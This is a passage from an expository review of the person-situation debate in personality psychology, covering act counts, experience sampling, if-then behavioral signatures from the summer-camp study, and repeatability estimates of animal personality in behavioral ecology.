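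Averaging over different acts doesn't always succeed, either. In 1982 Debbie Moskowitz recorded five kinds of dominant behavior in children, such as giving commands, and five kinds of dependent behavior, such as seeking help, over eight weeks. For dominance, the average of four kinds predicted the fifth better than any one of them did. For dependency it didn't, and the five kinds were only weakly related even after eight weeks of averaging. This failure helps the case for averaging because it shows that the method can give a negative result, which is consistent with the formula, since it gives zero for any number of situations if r is zero.

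Thomas Monson and colleagues raised another objection to averaging in 1982. They argued that questionnaires predict a collection of behaviors better than a single behavior because a collection is more likely to include at least one behavior from a predictable setting. They showed that when a set already contained a predictable behavior, adding others did not raise the correlation with questionnaire scores. They concluded that psychologists should find out when single acts are predictable instead of averaging by default.

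### Counting acts

Epstein used averages to measure traits, which he considered broad response tendencies. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, went further and defined the trait as the count of acts. On their definition, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period, compared with a norm. To find out which of two people is more dominant, an observer follows both for a week, counts their dominant acts and compares the totals.

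Buss and Craik took this explicitly behavior-only definition of a trait from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who held that calling someone generous sums up the general trend of that person's conduct so far. In his view, one mean act doesn't refute the description, and people can settle a dispute about it only by weighing one set of actual incidents against another.

This kind of definition needs a list of acts that count as examples of the trait. Buss and Craik asked undergraduates to think of the three most dominant women or men they knew and to write down five acts that showed their dominance. After removing duplicates, vague answers and adjectives, the researchers had 100 acts. They repeated the procedure for five other traits (agreeable, aloof, gregarious, quarrelsome and submissive), though for aloofness they needed extra suggestions from experts. Panels of judges then rated how good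 an example of its trait each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the best examples of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else was among the poorest.

This procedure partly answers Allport's question about who decides which acts belong together. The judges decide before anyone looks at a particular person's record, so a researcher can't rescue a trait by regrouping the acts afterward. But individual judges agreed only weakly. The ratings of any two judges correlated only .20 on average for dominant acts, and .12 for agreeable ones. The ratings of dominant acts had a reliability of .95 only because they were averaged over 79 judges. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this increase, as it does when behavior is averaged over days or situations. The list of dominant acts therefore reflects a shared idea of dominance that shows clearly in the average of a large group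 but only faintly in any one judge's ratings.

The choice of acts still affects the results. Krahé describes a 1980 study in which Buss and Craik compared two established dominance questionnaires with participants' reports of how often they had performed each of the 100 acts. Single acts correlated only about .10 to .20 with the questionnaires. The combined total for the 25 acts that judges considered most typical of dominance correlated between .31 and .67. The correlations fell steadily as the groups of 25 acts became less typical, so combining many acts wasn't enough unless they were good examples of the trait.

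Jack Block objected that most such studies relied on people's memories of their own acts. Participants who think of themselves as dominant may remember giving more orders than they gave, which would raise the correlation between reported acts and questionnaire scores. This is a serious problem for a definition whose appeal is that it rests on behavior, but it is a fault in the studies rather than the definition. Observers could count the acts instead, at much greater expense.

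Block also objected to the definition. He thought that by only counting acts, Buss and Craik ignored psychology's task of explaining behavior. They had chosen this limit deliberately. They argued that a glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and that calling it brittle doesn't add a cause. Counting shows which regularities in behavior need explaining, and researchers then have to look for the explanation in genes, social roles or something else.

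This is an adequate reply to Block, but the limit matters in practice. If Mary is promoted, moves abroad or starts taking medication, one cannot tell from a record of her arrogant acts whether they will continue. To judge that, one needs to know why she performed them.

Unequal opportunities make bravery hard to judge, and they also distort a plain count of acts. A manager who attends twenty meetings a week will issue more orders than a night guard who works alone, even if the guard gives orders whenever someone is there to hear them. Krahé notes that the original approach did not explicitly account for the situations that elicit acts. In 1985 Buss began to address this by also counting the acts that other people direct at a person. Dividing the number of acts by the number of opportunities would be a more direct remedy, but it requires recording the situations in which the person did nothing.

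Two people can also reach the same total in different ways. One might give forty orders to a younger brother, while another gives one order to each of forty people. They are equally dominant by the basic count, but Buss and Craik also proposed separate indices for the variety of acts and the range of situations, which would distinguish them.

### Traits as distributions of momentary states

William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) defines a trait as a distribution of states, which retains more information than an average or a count. A state is how a person is acting at a particular moment, for example how extraverted they are being. A talkative person and a quiet one may both have moments at every level of extraversion, but the talkative person has more moments at the high levels.

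Fleeson measured these distributions with experience sampling, in which people report several times a day on what they are doing as they go about their lives. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes how participants might carry a small electronic organizer for a few weeks and rate their current behavior from 1 to 7 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. The 2001 article reports three studies of this kind, each lasting two to three weeks.

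The typical participant regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. A person's ratings varied more from one occasion to another than average ratings varied between people, and behavior fluctuated about as much as emotion did. On this evidence, calling someone an extravert is a poor description of how that person is behaving at a given moment. But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings over a week, the averages from one week typically correlated at around .9 with those from another.

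Later studies have found a somewhat more even division. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reported that differences between people accounted for 31% to 55% of the variance in older adults' behavior, depending on the trait, and the rest was within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, published in 2026, reported that differences between people accounted for 48% of the variance in extraverted states and 58% in agreeable ones.

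These shares are much larger than the person effects in the invented example, but they are a different quantity because participants in experience-sampling studies are not all in the same situations. Someone who spends every day with close friends may report more extraverted behavior than someone who spends every day in a library, and this counts as a difference between people. Habitual reactions to situations that fill much of a person's week also count as differences between people. The between-person share therefore can't substitute for P or show how far people would keep their rank order if they all moved from the library to a party.

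An average correlation near .9 is expected with shares of this size. If differences between people account for 31% of the variance in single reports, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of .94 between averages of 35 reports, or five a day for a week. Behavior can therefore vary widely from moment to moment while its weekly averages remain very stable, for the same reason that Epstein's .36 and .88 were compatible.

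Participants in Fleeson's studies rated themselves, so the ratings might reflect how they saw their behavior as much as the behavior itself. Observers' ratings in the later laboratory sessions also showed stable averages and large variation within each person, which eases this concern about the general pattern.

Fleeson found that a person's distribution of behavior has other stable features besides its average. For example, some people reliably vary more than others. People's variability in extraversion was related to how strongly they reacted to relevant cues, such as, perhaps, the arrival of a group of friends. Averaging would discard this variability as noise. Two people with the same average could differ for years in how much they vary, and on Fleeson's definition that is a difference in their traits.

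As a description, the distribution satisfies a behavior-only trait definition, at least when observers provide the ratings. Fleeson later added causes to this description. In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2014) argue that a trait has a descriptive part, which is the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, which consists of the mechanisms that make people react differently to situations, including their goals, beliefs and interpretations of events. This partly answers Block's complaint about counting acts. The whole theory is therefore no longer a behavior-only definition, although a researcher can use the descriptive part without accepting the proposed causes.

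### Predicting averages and predicting single acts

Fleeson thinks the debate is over because both sides were right. People who emphasized situations were right about momentary behavior, and people who emphasized traits were right about behavior over weeks. This is a fair account of the correlations, but it leaves open whether a person needs to know about momentary behavior or behavior over weeks, which depends on the decision they are making.

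W. W. Norton's textbook chapter argues that trait judgments are usually about the long run. Someone choosing a roommate wants to know how tidy a candidate will be over a year, and one bad evening hardly matters, so an average is the right measure. In the invented example, children's averages over 10 situations correlate .73 with their averages over 10 others. If scores follow a bell curve, using a child's first average to predict whether the second will be above or below the midpoint would be right about 76% of the time.

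The same average is much less useful for predicting what the child will do on one occasion in a new situation. Its correlation with that single act is about .40, and predictions would be right about 63% of the time. With 20 situations the correlation would rise only to .43, and even with an unlimited number it could not exceed .46, because the new act also depends on the child's reaction to that situation and on whatever else happens that day. Averages of behavior can therefore predict a single act only as well as a general trait allows, which is the same limit that applied to questionnaires.

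Mischel and Shoda compare averaging behavior over many occasions to studying climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, and the difference is a clue to its causes. But meteorologists who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting tomorrow's weather and would learn less about the processes that produce it.

Averaging also removes some variation that recurs whenever the situation does. If the two children at the summer camp met warnings and friendly approaches equally often, they could have the same average, the same count of aggressive acts and even the same distribution of states, so a counselor with only those figures couldn't tell them apart.

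## The reply from stable if-then patterns, 1987 onward

In 1987 Jack Wright and Walter Mischel proposed that a disposition is a set of conditional statements, each linking a kind of situation to the probability of a kind of behavior. On this view, "he is aggressive" stands for statements such as "if a peer teases him, he will probably hit back" and "if an adult warns him, he will probably swear". A counselor with such a list for each of the two camp children could tell them apart even if their averages were identical.

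Each statement gives a rate per encounter, so the list also avoids the distortion in a plain count of acts when people have unequal opportunities to act. A behavior-only version of the proposal still has to leave out any condition the person has never encountered.

The list is useful only if its statements stay true from one month to the next. Wright, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda tested this at a summer camp.

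### Choosing the situations

Newcomb, like Hartshorne and May, divided situations by place and activity. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations and point out that even a very stable reaction to one of them has limited use. Knowing that a boy always quarrels at woodwork, for example, does little to help his parents predict how he will behave at home. Psychological situations, such as being teased by a peer, can occur at woodwork, at lunch or on the bus home. A boy's typical reaction to teasing might therefore help predict his behavior in places where nobody has yet observed him.

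To find out which psychological situations mattered at the camp, Wright and Mischel first asked children and staff to tell "everything about [child], so I will know him as well as you do". People often qualified their descriptions with phrases such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers sorted these phrases by similarity and found that they differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child.

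They then chose five situations that combined these features, happened often in many parts of the camp and were easy for an observer to recognize:

- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity
- a peer made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

Mischel and Shoda argue that behavior will vary meaningfully only across situations that differ in ways that matter to the people in them. If researchers choose trivial distinctions, the resulting profiles will be unstable. This is reasonable, but a researcher who finds unstable profiles can always blame the choice of situations. Interviewing people at the camp first gave some protection against this. Buss and Craik had similar protection because their judges rated acts before anyone examined a particular person's record.

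The word "psychological" can also bring inner causes into what looks like a description of behavior. In *Situation Change*, Rauthmann and Sherman (2016) distinguish cues (physical facts, such as how many people are present) from characteristics (the meanings people give to those cues). They note that if only the person in the situation rates its characteristics, the rating is a perception and so belongs to the person. For example, a boy may take milk spilled on him in a cafeteria line as teasing. A behavior-only definition can include "if a peer teases him" when an observer decides what counts as teasing, but it cannot include "if he feels teased."

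### The summer-camp study

The camp was a residential treatment program for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. Mischel describes the research as a follow-up to Newcomb's camp study, now with video cameras and computers. Over six weeks, trained observers unobtrusively watched each child for an average of 167 hours, or about four hours a day. They recorded behavior such as verbal aggression, whining, compliance and prosocial talk each time one of the five situations arose.

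The children's rank order in aggression was fairly inconsistent from one type of situation to another, in line with Newcomb's earlier findings. The new question was whether each child's pattern of aggression across the five situations would recur.

In their answer, published in 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright calculated how likely each child was to behave in a given way in each of five situations. They then standardized the figures within each situation, so that each score showed how many standard deviations the child was above or below the group's mean. They did this for two separate samples of occasions and, for each child, correlated the two sets of five scores.

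The figures below are for an invented child. The percentages show how often an encounter led to verbal aggression.

| Situation | Group mean (standard deviation) | Child, first sample | Standardized | Child, second sample | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer teases | 30% (15) | 30% | 0.0 | 36% | 0.4 |
| Adult warns | 20% (10) | 40% | 2.0 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Adult gives time out | 25% (10) | 30% | 0.5 | 20% | –0.5 |
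| Peer approaches | 10% (5) | 5% | –1.0 | 6% | –0.8 |
| Adult praises | 5% (5) | 5% | 0.0 | 9% | 0.8 |

The two standardized columns correlate .77, which is this child's profile stability. The raw percentages correlate .92, but much of that agreement reflects a pattern common to most children, who swear more when someone teases them than when someone praises them. Because of this pattern, the child's first set of percentages correlates .82 with the group means. Standardizing removes the shared pattern.

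Shared norms can also distort comparisons between countries. Locke (2017) found that people's ideas about how one should behave fully explained why self-consistency was low in Japan. After Locke removed shared and socially approved patterns, individuals still showed robust consistency in every country studied, including Japan.

Mischel and Shoda report the average profile stability at the camp for each kind of behavior, first across all five situations and then across only the three unpleasant ones.

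| Behavior | Five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

All four averages across the five situations were significantly above zero, so the variation that remained after standardizing was not only noise. Nearly half of the variation in a child's standardized profile recurred in the second sample for verbal aggression, compared with about a fifth for prosocial talk.

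The second column rules out the simple explanation that some children just react worse than others to anything unpleasant. That would make their profiles stable across all five situations, but it wouldn't produce a stable pattern among teasing, warnings and time out. For verbal aggression and compliance, the averages were essentially as high for these three situations as for all five.

Profile stability varied widely from child to child. Child 9, who reacted strongly to adults' warnings, with a score more than two standard deviations above the group's average, had a profile stability of .89. Child 28, who was most aggressive when peers made friendly approaches, had a profile stability of .49.

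### Correlations over five situations

A correlation over five pairs of numbers is very unreliable. If each child's standardized scores were normally distributed noise, about one child in five would reach .49 or higher, and about one in fifty would reach .89. With only three situations, chance alone would give half of all children correlations above .71 or below –.71. The stability of .49 is therefore weak evidence that Child 28 has a lasting pattern, and even .89 is less impressive for a child the researchers chose as an illustration.

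The averages are much more reliable because chance errors in different children's correlations largely cancel out. If fifty children's profiles across five situations were pure noise, their average correlation would usually fall within .14 of zero, well below .47. The camp study is good evidence that stable patterns were common in this group but poor evidence about any particular child.

Low profile stability is also ambiguous. Suppose a girl's aggression stays one standard deviation above the group's average in every situation, apart from a little random variation. She is highly consistent in the trait sense, but because her profile is flat, her profile stability will be about zero. A completely erratic child would have the same result. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check how much each child's scores vary as well as whether the pattern recurs.

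Standardizing creates a further difficulty when a behavior is rare, because a single incident can dominate a child's whole profile. Mischel and Shoda explain that only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise, which is why the first column has no figure for physical aggression. In a group of fifty, that child's standardized score for the situation would have been 7, however mild the incident.

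A child can have a stable profile without having a distinctive way of reacting to situations. Suppose children differed only in their general level of aggressiveness, and this level affected behavior strongly after teasing but hardly at all after praise. Every very aggressive child would then be far more aggressive than average after teasing and only slightly more after praise. These children's profiles would be stable, but they would all have the same shape, and one number per child would be enough to predict them.

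If that explanation is right, children with the same overall level should have the same profile. Children 9 and 28 had similar overall levels but nearly opposite profiles, which is evidence against it, though two selected children aren't enough to show whether it is wrong. A stronger test would compare the profiles of all the children with similar overall levels.

### People who see themselves as consistent

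In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen had tried to explain why people seem consistent in daily life when research finds little consistency. They argued that psychologists usually assume every trait applies to everyone. If friendliness applies to only some people, the inconsistency of the rest will hide those people's consistency. Bem and Allen therefore asked people how consistent they were on a trait, and expected those who called themselves consistent to keep their rank order across situations.

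Their first results were encouraging, but the larger study at Carleton College did not support the prediction. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who considered themselves variable. Mischel and Peake found the same when they reexamined Bem and Allen's results. How consistent students considered themselves was related only to how stable their behavior was over time.

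Mischel and Shoda reexamined the Carleton data in 1995 and calculated the stability of each student's profile. Stability averaged nearly .5 among students who saw themselves as consistent and was trivial among the rest. Mischel and Shoda concluded that people's sense of their own consistency reflects a real, stable pattern of behavior that earlier research had not measured.

Another possible explanation is that students who called themselves consistent simply had less random variation in their behavior. People may well know how steady they are without knowing anything about the shape of their profiles. Less random variation raises all three coefficients, but by different amounts. When averaging reduced the residual in the invented example from .30 to .075, cross-situational consistency rose by only about .10, whereas temporal stability and profile stability each rose by more than .25. A difference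 of .10 would be hard to detect when comparing two groups drawn from 63 students. The higher profile stability reported in 1995 could therefore be largely a consequence of the higher temporal stability that Mischel and Peake had reported in 1982.

Bem and Allen's more general idea, that some people are more consistent than others, has had more success. W. W. Norton's *People Are Inconsistent* cites several studies that associate consistent behavior with maturity and good mental health. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* reports that employees with more consistent personalities also varied less in how much they did for their organization beyond their formal duties. That result held after the researchers controlled for average trait levels. But the employees rated their own personality, situations and conduct, so some of the consistency may reflect how they filled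 in the surveys.

### The cognitive-affective system theory

Up to this point, a signature is a statement about recorded behavior. Mischel and Shoda wanted to explain it as well. Their cognitive-affective system theory of 1995 describes personality as a network of mental units of five types:

- encodings, or how the person categorizes people and events
- expectancies and beliefs
- feelings
- goals and values
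- competencies and plans for controlling one's own behavior

Features of a situation activate some of these units, which then activate or inhibit others until the person acts. People differ both in how easily particular units become active, as earlier theories had held, and in how the units are connected.

Mischel and Shoda give the example of a person waiting for medical test results. The person notices something in the situation that suggests a threat to their health and becomes anxious, which leads them to search for further signs of danger. The threat also activates a belief that nothing can be done, which increases the anxiety and makes the person expect a bad outcome. That expectation activates defensive plans. Someone whose thoughts and feelings are connected differently might notice the same things and calmly read a magazine.

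According to the theory, the connections between units stay much the same, while the units that are active change with the situation. If a woman gets irritated when people ignore her and a man gets irritated when people tell him personal stories, a quiet office will annoy her and a talkative one will annoy him. They may be equally irritable overall, and each will behave differently in the two offices even though neither personality has changed.

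To check whether such a system could produce the patterns found at the camp, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people on a computer. Each person had a different set of connections, and the program exposed everyone to 15 situations. Their average profile stability was .66, and 90 of the 100 had values above .20. They also differed in their average level of behavior, even though the program contained no unit for a general disposition.

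This second result matters for trait theory because it means a stable average needn't come from a corresponding inner quantity. People can be more aggressive than others on the whole without having more of anything called aggressiveness. The .66 is less informative because, as Mischel and Shoda acknowledge, its exact size depends on how much unpredictability the programmers put in. The simulation shows that a network of this kind could produce stable signatures, but many other mechanisms could produce the same profiles, so it can't establish that human signatures come from such a network.

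In this theory, encodings, beliefs and goals produce the profile, so personality is not defined by behavior alone. Two children with identical profiles would have different personalities if one acted out of fear and the other out of a wish for attention.

People readily infer motives from patterns of behavior. Mischel describes a man who is aggressive toward people he has power over and exceptionally friendly toward those who have power over him. Most readers will form a view of what he wants. Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, found that people use a stable signature to infer someone's motives, correctly or not, and that these inferences influence the traits they attribute to that person.

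Funder asks whether describing people by what they do in particular situations reinvents the behaviorism of John Watson, who studied responses to stimuli and avoided talk of the mind. The 1995 theory is not behaviorist in this sense, because it includes beliefs and feelings. The criticism applies more closely to the if-then profile on its own, but that is a problem only if the profile is expected to explain the behavior it describes.

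### Averages are more stable than signatures

Funder's main objection is that signatures are hard to measure reliably, because a signature is only what remains after the averages are subtracted. He cites a 2008 study by Marc Fournier, Debbie Moskowitz and David Zuroff that measured both general dispositions and signatures in the same people. The dispositions had stabilities of around .80 and the signatures about .30. Funder calls the latter "a number that might sound familiar", apparently referring to the .30 that Mischel gave in 1968 as the usual upper limit for correlations between trait measures and behavior.

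The figures are a good reason to be cautious about predicting behavior from a signature, but they don't establish that the interaction matters less than the person effect. An average draws on every observation of a person, while each point in a profile draws on only a few. Suppose an observer records children once in each of five situations and later repeats the exercise. With the variance shares of the invented example, in which the interaction is larger than the person effect, the children's averages would correlate about .77 between the two rounds, but expected profile stability would be only .45.

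An observer still needs many more occasions to learn a person's pattern than to learn the person's average, and a pattern based on too few occasions will be misleading. At the camp, profiles of just five points took 167 hours of observation per child.

### Later tests

People also choose many of their situations, which makes signatures harder to study outside a camp. For *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency* (2010), Sherman, Nave and Funder asked 202 undergraduates, four times over four weeks, to describe a situation from the previous day and rate both it and their own behavior. Independent judges also rated the situations from these descriptions. A student's four situations tended to resemble one another more than they resembled other students' situations, and students behaved more consistently when their situations were more alike. Some apparent consistency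 therefore comes from people returning to similar situations.

Similarity between situations predicted consistent behavior especially well when the students judged the similarity themselves. This fits Mischel and Shoda's view that what a situation means to a person matters more than where it happens. But the students also rated their own behavior, so a student who remembered two situations as alike may also have remembered behaving alike in both. Sherman and colleagues found that personality still predicted consistency after they controlled for the similarity of the situations. The more consistent students described themselves as calm and relaxed, among other things.

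Comparing signatures across studies would be easier if psychologists agreed on a list of situations. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007) called the lack of such a list an obstacle, including for Wright and Mischel's conditional approach. There are now several competing lists. *Individual differences and personality traits across situations* names DIAMONDS, the Situation Five and CAPTION. DIAMONDS describes situations by eight characteristics, including whether there is work to do, whether someone is under threat and whether mistrust is an issue.

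With these characteristics, psychologists can describe a person's reactions without a separate entry for every situation. If a student becomes more talkative as situations become more sociable, the steepness of that relationship can be expressed as a single number, which psychologists call a contingency. Behavioral ecologists use a similar idea, the reaction norm.

Five studies of everyday life, with 952 participants and more than 32,000 reports, measured how each person's momentary personality states varied with the DIAMONDS characteristics of their situations. These contingencies differed substantially between people. Their average reliability was .47, and their short-term stability was .43 after correction for measurement error. They were only weakly and inconsistently related to people's average states or personality questionnaire scores, so they seem to contain information that those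 measures leave out.

People encounter different situations in daily life, so two large online studies showed all participants, 1,440 people in total, the same pictures or first-person videos. They found a large person-by-situation interaction in how people said they would respond, and sizable differences between people in their if-then contingencies. Questionnaire traits accounted for very little of those differences. This is further evidence against the idea that a single general trait produces the profiles by affecting behavior more in some situations than in others. However, people might act differently in the real situations than they said they would.

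The project description for *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a German Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft project that began in 2024, criticizes earlier work on contingencies more broadly for relying almost entirely on a single method, often self-report. A person who rates both how threatening a meeting was and how nervously he behaved may consistently link the two in his answers, whatever he did in the meeting. Such studies do little to help a behavior-only definition unless observers supply at least one of the two ratings.

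Smartphone records avoid self-report. In *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age*, Shaw, Taylor and colleagues (2022) repeated the camp analysis on 780 people, treating 21 common apps as the situations. They recorded how often and how long each person used each app every day, and standardized both measures against the whole sample. They had an average of almost 37 days of data per person, which let them compare far more profiles than anyone could observe at a camp.

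The number of times people opened each app correlated .73 on average between two days from the same person and .30 between days from two different people. When Shaw and colleagues averaged the days within each half of a person's record, the correlations between halves were .89 for the same person and .23 for different people. They also trained a program on six days of each person's records and tested whether it could identify the owner of a seventh day. It was right 36% of the time, while guessing would have been right about once in 780 attempts. The owner was among its ten most likely candidates 73% of the time.

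Standardizing should have removed what people have in common, but the correlation of .30 between strangers indicates that some of it remained. One likely reason is that everyone who leaves an app unopened gets the same score for it that day. The correlation of .73 should therefore be compared with .30 rather than zero, and the same check would be worthwhile in any study of signatures.

It is less clear whether these are if-then signatures. At the camp, another child did the teasing and the observer recorded how the child being observed responded. On a phone, opening Twitter is supposed to be a response to the situation Twitter presents, but the person isn't in that situation until the app is open. Someone without a Twitter account will have a stable score for it but no reaction to it. The study is strong evidence that people have recognizable habits, but only indirect evidence that they have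 stable reactions to events they didn't choose.

Funder also asks where signatures come from and whether, like traits, they matter elsewhere in people's lives. There has been less work on this. In one study, researchers measured contingencies while employees worked on common tasks in a laboratory, and found an association with supervisors' ratings of job performance six months later. This is the kind of evidence Funder wanted, but researchers have found far more such associations for general traits.

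### Local traits

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris used the same psychological research to criticize theories of virtue. He argued that few people have global traits such as courage or compassion, which would show in all kinds of relevant situations. They may instead have local traits, which are stable but confined to particular circumstances. A man might reliably be brave when sailing with friends in rough weather but show no courage in an argument with his employer.

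A local trait corresponds to one cell in the table of individuals and situations, when the person's score in that cell recurs. A signature describes the person's whole row relative to what is usual. The sailor's bravery at sea could be part of a distinctive pattern, or he might be brave everywhere, in which case he would have many local traits and a flat profile. Doris's definition does not require a person's local traits to fit together, whereas Mischel and Shoda think a single system produces the whole pattern. *Micro-Discipline*, a theoretical paper from 2026, likewise treats a coherent character as something that can develop from patterned responses to repeated situations.

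One reply to Doris is that dividing traits into local ones has no natural stopping point. Funder makes this objection to narrow traits in general and quotes Albert Bandura, who made fun of dividing an athletic self into a golfing self, and then into a driving self, a fairway self and a putting self. The sailor may be brave in high winds but not in fog, or with some friends but not others. Each division makes the description more precise but less useful, and eventually it only describes what he did on one afternoon.

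Researchers can use repeated observation to decide when to stop dividing situations. Separating fog from wind is worthwhile if it improves predictions of what the sailor does on later voyages; otherwise, the two belong together. The camp researchers' distinction among teasing, warnings and time out passed a similar test for verbal aggression and compliance, because the children's patterns across the three recurred, but it did not clearly pass for whining and prosocial talk.

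## How behavioral ecology came to define personality by repeatability

Animals can't describe their own personalities, so biologists who study animal personality have to rely on observing behavior. In *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) define animal personalities by behavior alone, as individual differences in behavior, or in sets of correlated behaviors, that are consistent over time or contexts.

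The definition of personality by repeatability took shape in the 2000s in behavioral ecology, which studies the ecological and evolutionary reasons for animal behavior. Andrew Sih and colleagues wrote about "behavioral syndromes" in 2004, and Denis Réale and colleagues about "temperament" in 2007. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) write in *The repeatability of behaviour* that both terms generally refer to behavior that is consistent through time and across situations.

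Most psychologists took traits for granted until Mischel challenged them, whereas behavioral ecologists started from nearly the opposite position. *Animal personality* (Carter, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) explains that ecologists had assumed evolution leads animals toward one best strategy, or a few that can coexist, and had treated the remaining variation between individuals as noise. Situationists had made much the same assumption about people. Ecologists became interested because some of this "noise" persisted, even when it seemed to harm the animal. A bold animal, for example, may win more food from its rivals but also take more risks around predators. Such differences are partly heritable, so ecologists wanted to know why natural selection had not removed them.

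The resemblance to the human debate is mostly a coincidence. Nettle and Penke (2010), in *Personality*, wrote that the literatures on human and animal personality had developed independently and made rather little reference to each other. Ecologists took repeatability from genetics, where most earlier researchers had measured it to set an upper limit on how heritable a behavior could be. The two fields did have some contact, as Penke (2007) thanks the ecologists Dingemanse, Réale, Sih and Bell for commenting on a paper about the genetics of human personality. But the fields were still noticeably separate when Ferreira, De Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging human and animal personality*, presented a behavioral test of reward sensitivity as a link between them.

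The phrase "over time or contexts" covers two kinds of consistency that psychologists had spent decades learning to separate. "Context" is also ambiguous. *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation* distinguishes a context, which is a type of activity such as feeding or parental care, from a situation, which is the environmental conditions, but notes that biologists don't always keep to the distinction. A claim that a bird is aggressive "across contexts" could mean that it is aggressive both at the feeder and at the nest, or at the nest in both warm and cold weather.

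### The formula and the 2009 meta-analysis

Repeatability is the share of variation in a behavior that lies among individuals rather than within them:

R = Vₐ / (Vₐ + Vᵥᵥ)

Repeatability is Vₐ / (Vₐ + V_w), where Vₐ is the variance among individuals and V_w is the variance within individuals over time. Suppose a biologist repeatedly measures how long each lizard in a group hides after a shadow passes over it. If the variance among the lizards is 37 and the variance within them is 63, repeatability is .37. It would be higher if the lizards differed more from one another or if each behaved more consistently.

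R is also the correlation to expect between two rounds of tests on the same animals, if the average doesn't change between rounds. If hiding times follow a bell curve and R is .37, a lizard that hides longer than most in the first round has about a 62% chance of doing so again in the second. If all the lizards get used to the shadow and hide for less time, this change adds to the variance within individuals and lowers R, unless the biologist first subtracts each round's average.

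Bell and colleagues collected 759 published estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species, leaving out domesticated and zoo animals. Each estimate came from measuring one behavior in the same individuals more than once. Sample sizes ranged from 5 to 1,318 individuals, and most studies measured each individual twice. The average repeatability was .37.

This average describes some kinds of behavior much better than others. Courtship accounted for 327 of the estimates and mate preference for 148. Activity, affiliation, aggression, exploration and responses to predators, which are closer to what people usually mean by personality, accounted for only 115, or about 15%. Aggression was among the most repeatable behaviors and activity among the least. Mate preference also had low repeatability, perhaps because a female learns about the available males during the first test and adjusts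 her choice in the second.

Bell and colleagues found that animals behaved more repeatably in the wild than in the laboratory. This surprised them because conditions vary more in the wild. They suggest that a varied environment may let animals settle into different small niches. If so, some of that repeatability comes from each animal returning to its own niche, just as some of people's apparent consistency comes from returning to similar situations.

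After excluding two unusually large studies, Bell and colleagues found higher repeatability when measurements were less than a year apart than when the interval was longer. They also warn that the published estimates may be too high, because geneticists tended to study behaviors they already suspected were heritable. Measurement error would lower the estimates, and most studies did not separate it from real changes in behavior.

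### Comparing .37 with Mischel's .30

An average repeatability of .37 does not show that animals are slightly more consistent than people, whose correlations seldom exceeded .30 in Mischel's review. Nor does it show that animals are four times as consistent, a figure reached by squaring .30 to get 9% of the variance and comparing that with .37.

Repeatability is already a share of variance, so .37 means 37% of the variance and should not be squared. Mischel's "personality coefficient" of .20 to .30 is the correlation between a questionnaire and a behavior. Bell and colleagues' data have no direct equivalent, because animals don't fill in questionnaires. The nearest equivalent would be the correlation between a perfect measure of each animal's long-run average and its behavior in one test. With a repeatability of .37, that correlation would be the square root of .37, or about .61.

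Most of the animal studies repeated the same test, so the comparable human figure is the temporal stability of single observations, rather than a correlation between two behaviors, such as Newcomb's, even though such correlations are on the same scale as repeatability. Temporal stability averaged .29 for conscientious behavior at Carleton College, and Epstein found .36 between single days for pleasant emotions. By this comparison, people and animals look about equally consistent, though the behaviors are so different that the similarity may mean little.

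Repeatability depends heavily on what researchers repeat and which variance they include, as the invented example from the first section shows. Its variance shares were .30 for situations (S), .15 for individuals (P), .25 for the interaction (PS) and .30 for the residual (E).

| How researchers calculate repeatability | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat one situation | (P + PS)/(P + PS + E) | .40/.70 ≈ .57 |
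| They use different situations and subtract each situation's mean | P/(P + PS + E) | .15/.70 ≈ .21 |
| They use different situations and leave the means in | P/(S + P + PS + E) | .15/1.00 = .15 |

All three figures describe the same individuals, and a researcher could report any of them as repeatability. An animal's particular reaction to a situation counts as a difference among individuals if every test uses that situation, but as variation within the individual if the situations vary.

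Many real estimates fall between these cases. Bell and colleagues intended repeatability to describe consistency through time, but they acknowledge that researchers often don't know exactly what situation an animal was in. The resulting estimates therefore also reflect consistency across unmeasured situations. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies of 25 species, avoids this confusion by separating repeats of the same task from different tasks meant to measure the same ability.

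A 2024 study of wild male elephants, *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, estimated repeatability separately for the individual and the social context. For aggression, the estimates were .14 and .27. If both are shares of the same total variation, removing the variation due to social context would raise the individual share to about .19, which is still only about half of the .37 average. The elephants' company changed between observations, so this difference doesn't show that they have weaker personalities than other animals.

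Averaging over more tests would also change the comparison. Bell and colleagues found that studies with more observations per animal did not report higher repeatability, because the repeatability formula always describes a single observation. If single tests correlated .37, averages of ten tests would correlate about .85 with averages of another ten, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Epstein's .88 should be compared with this .85 rather than with the .37 for single tests.

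### Reaction norms

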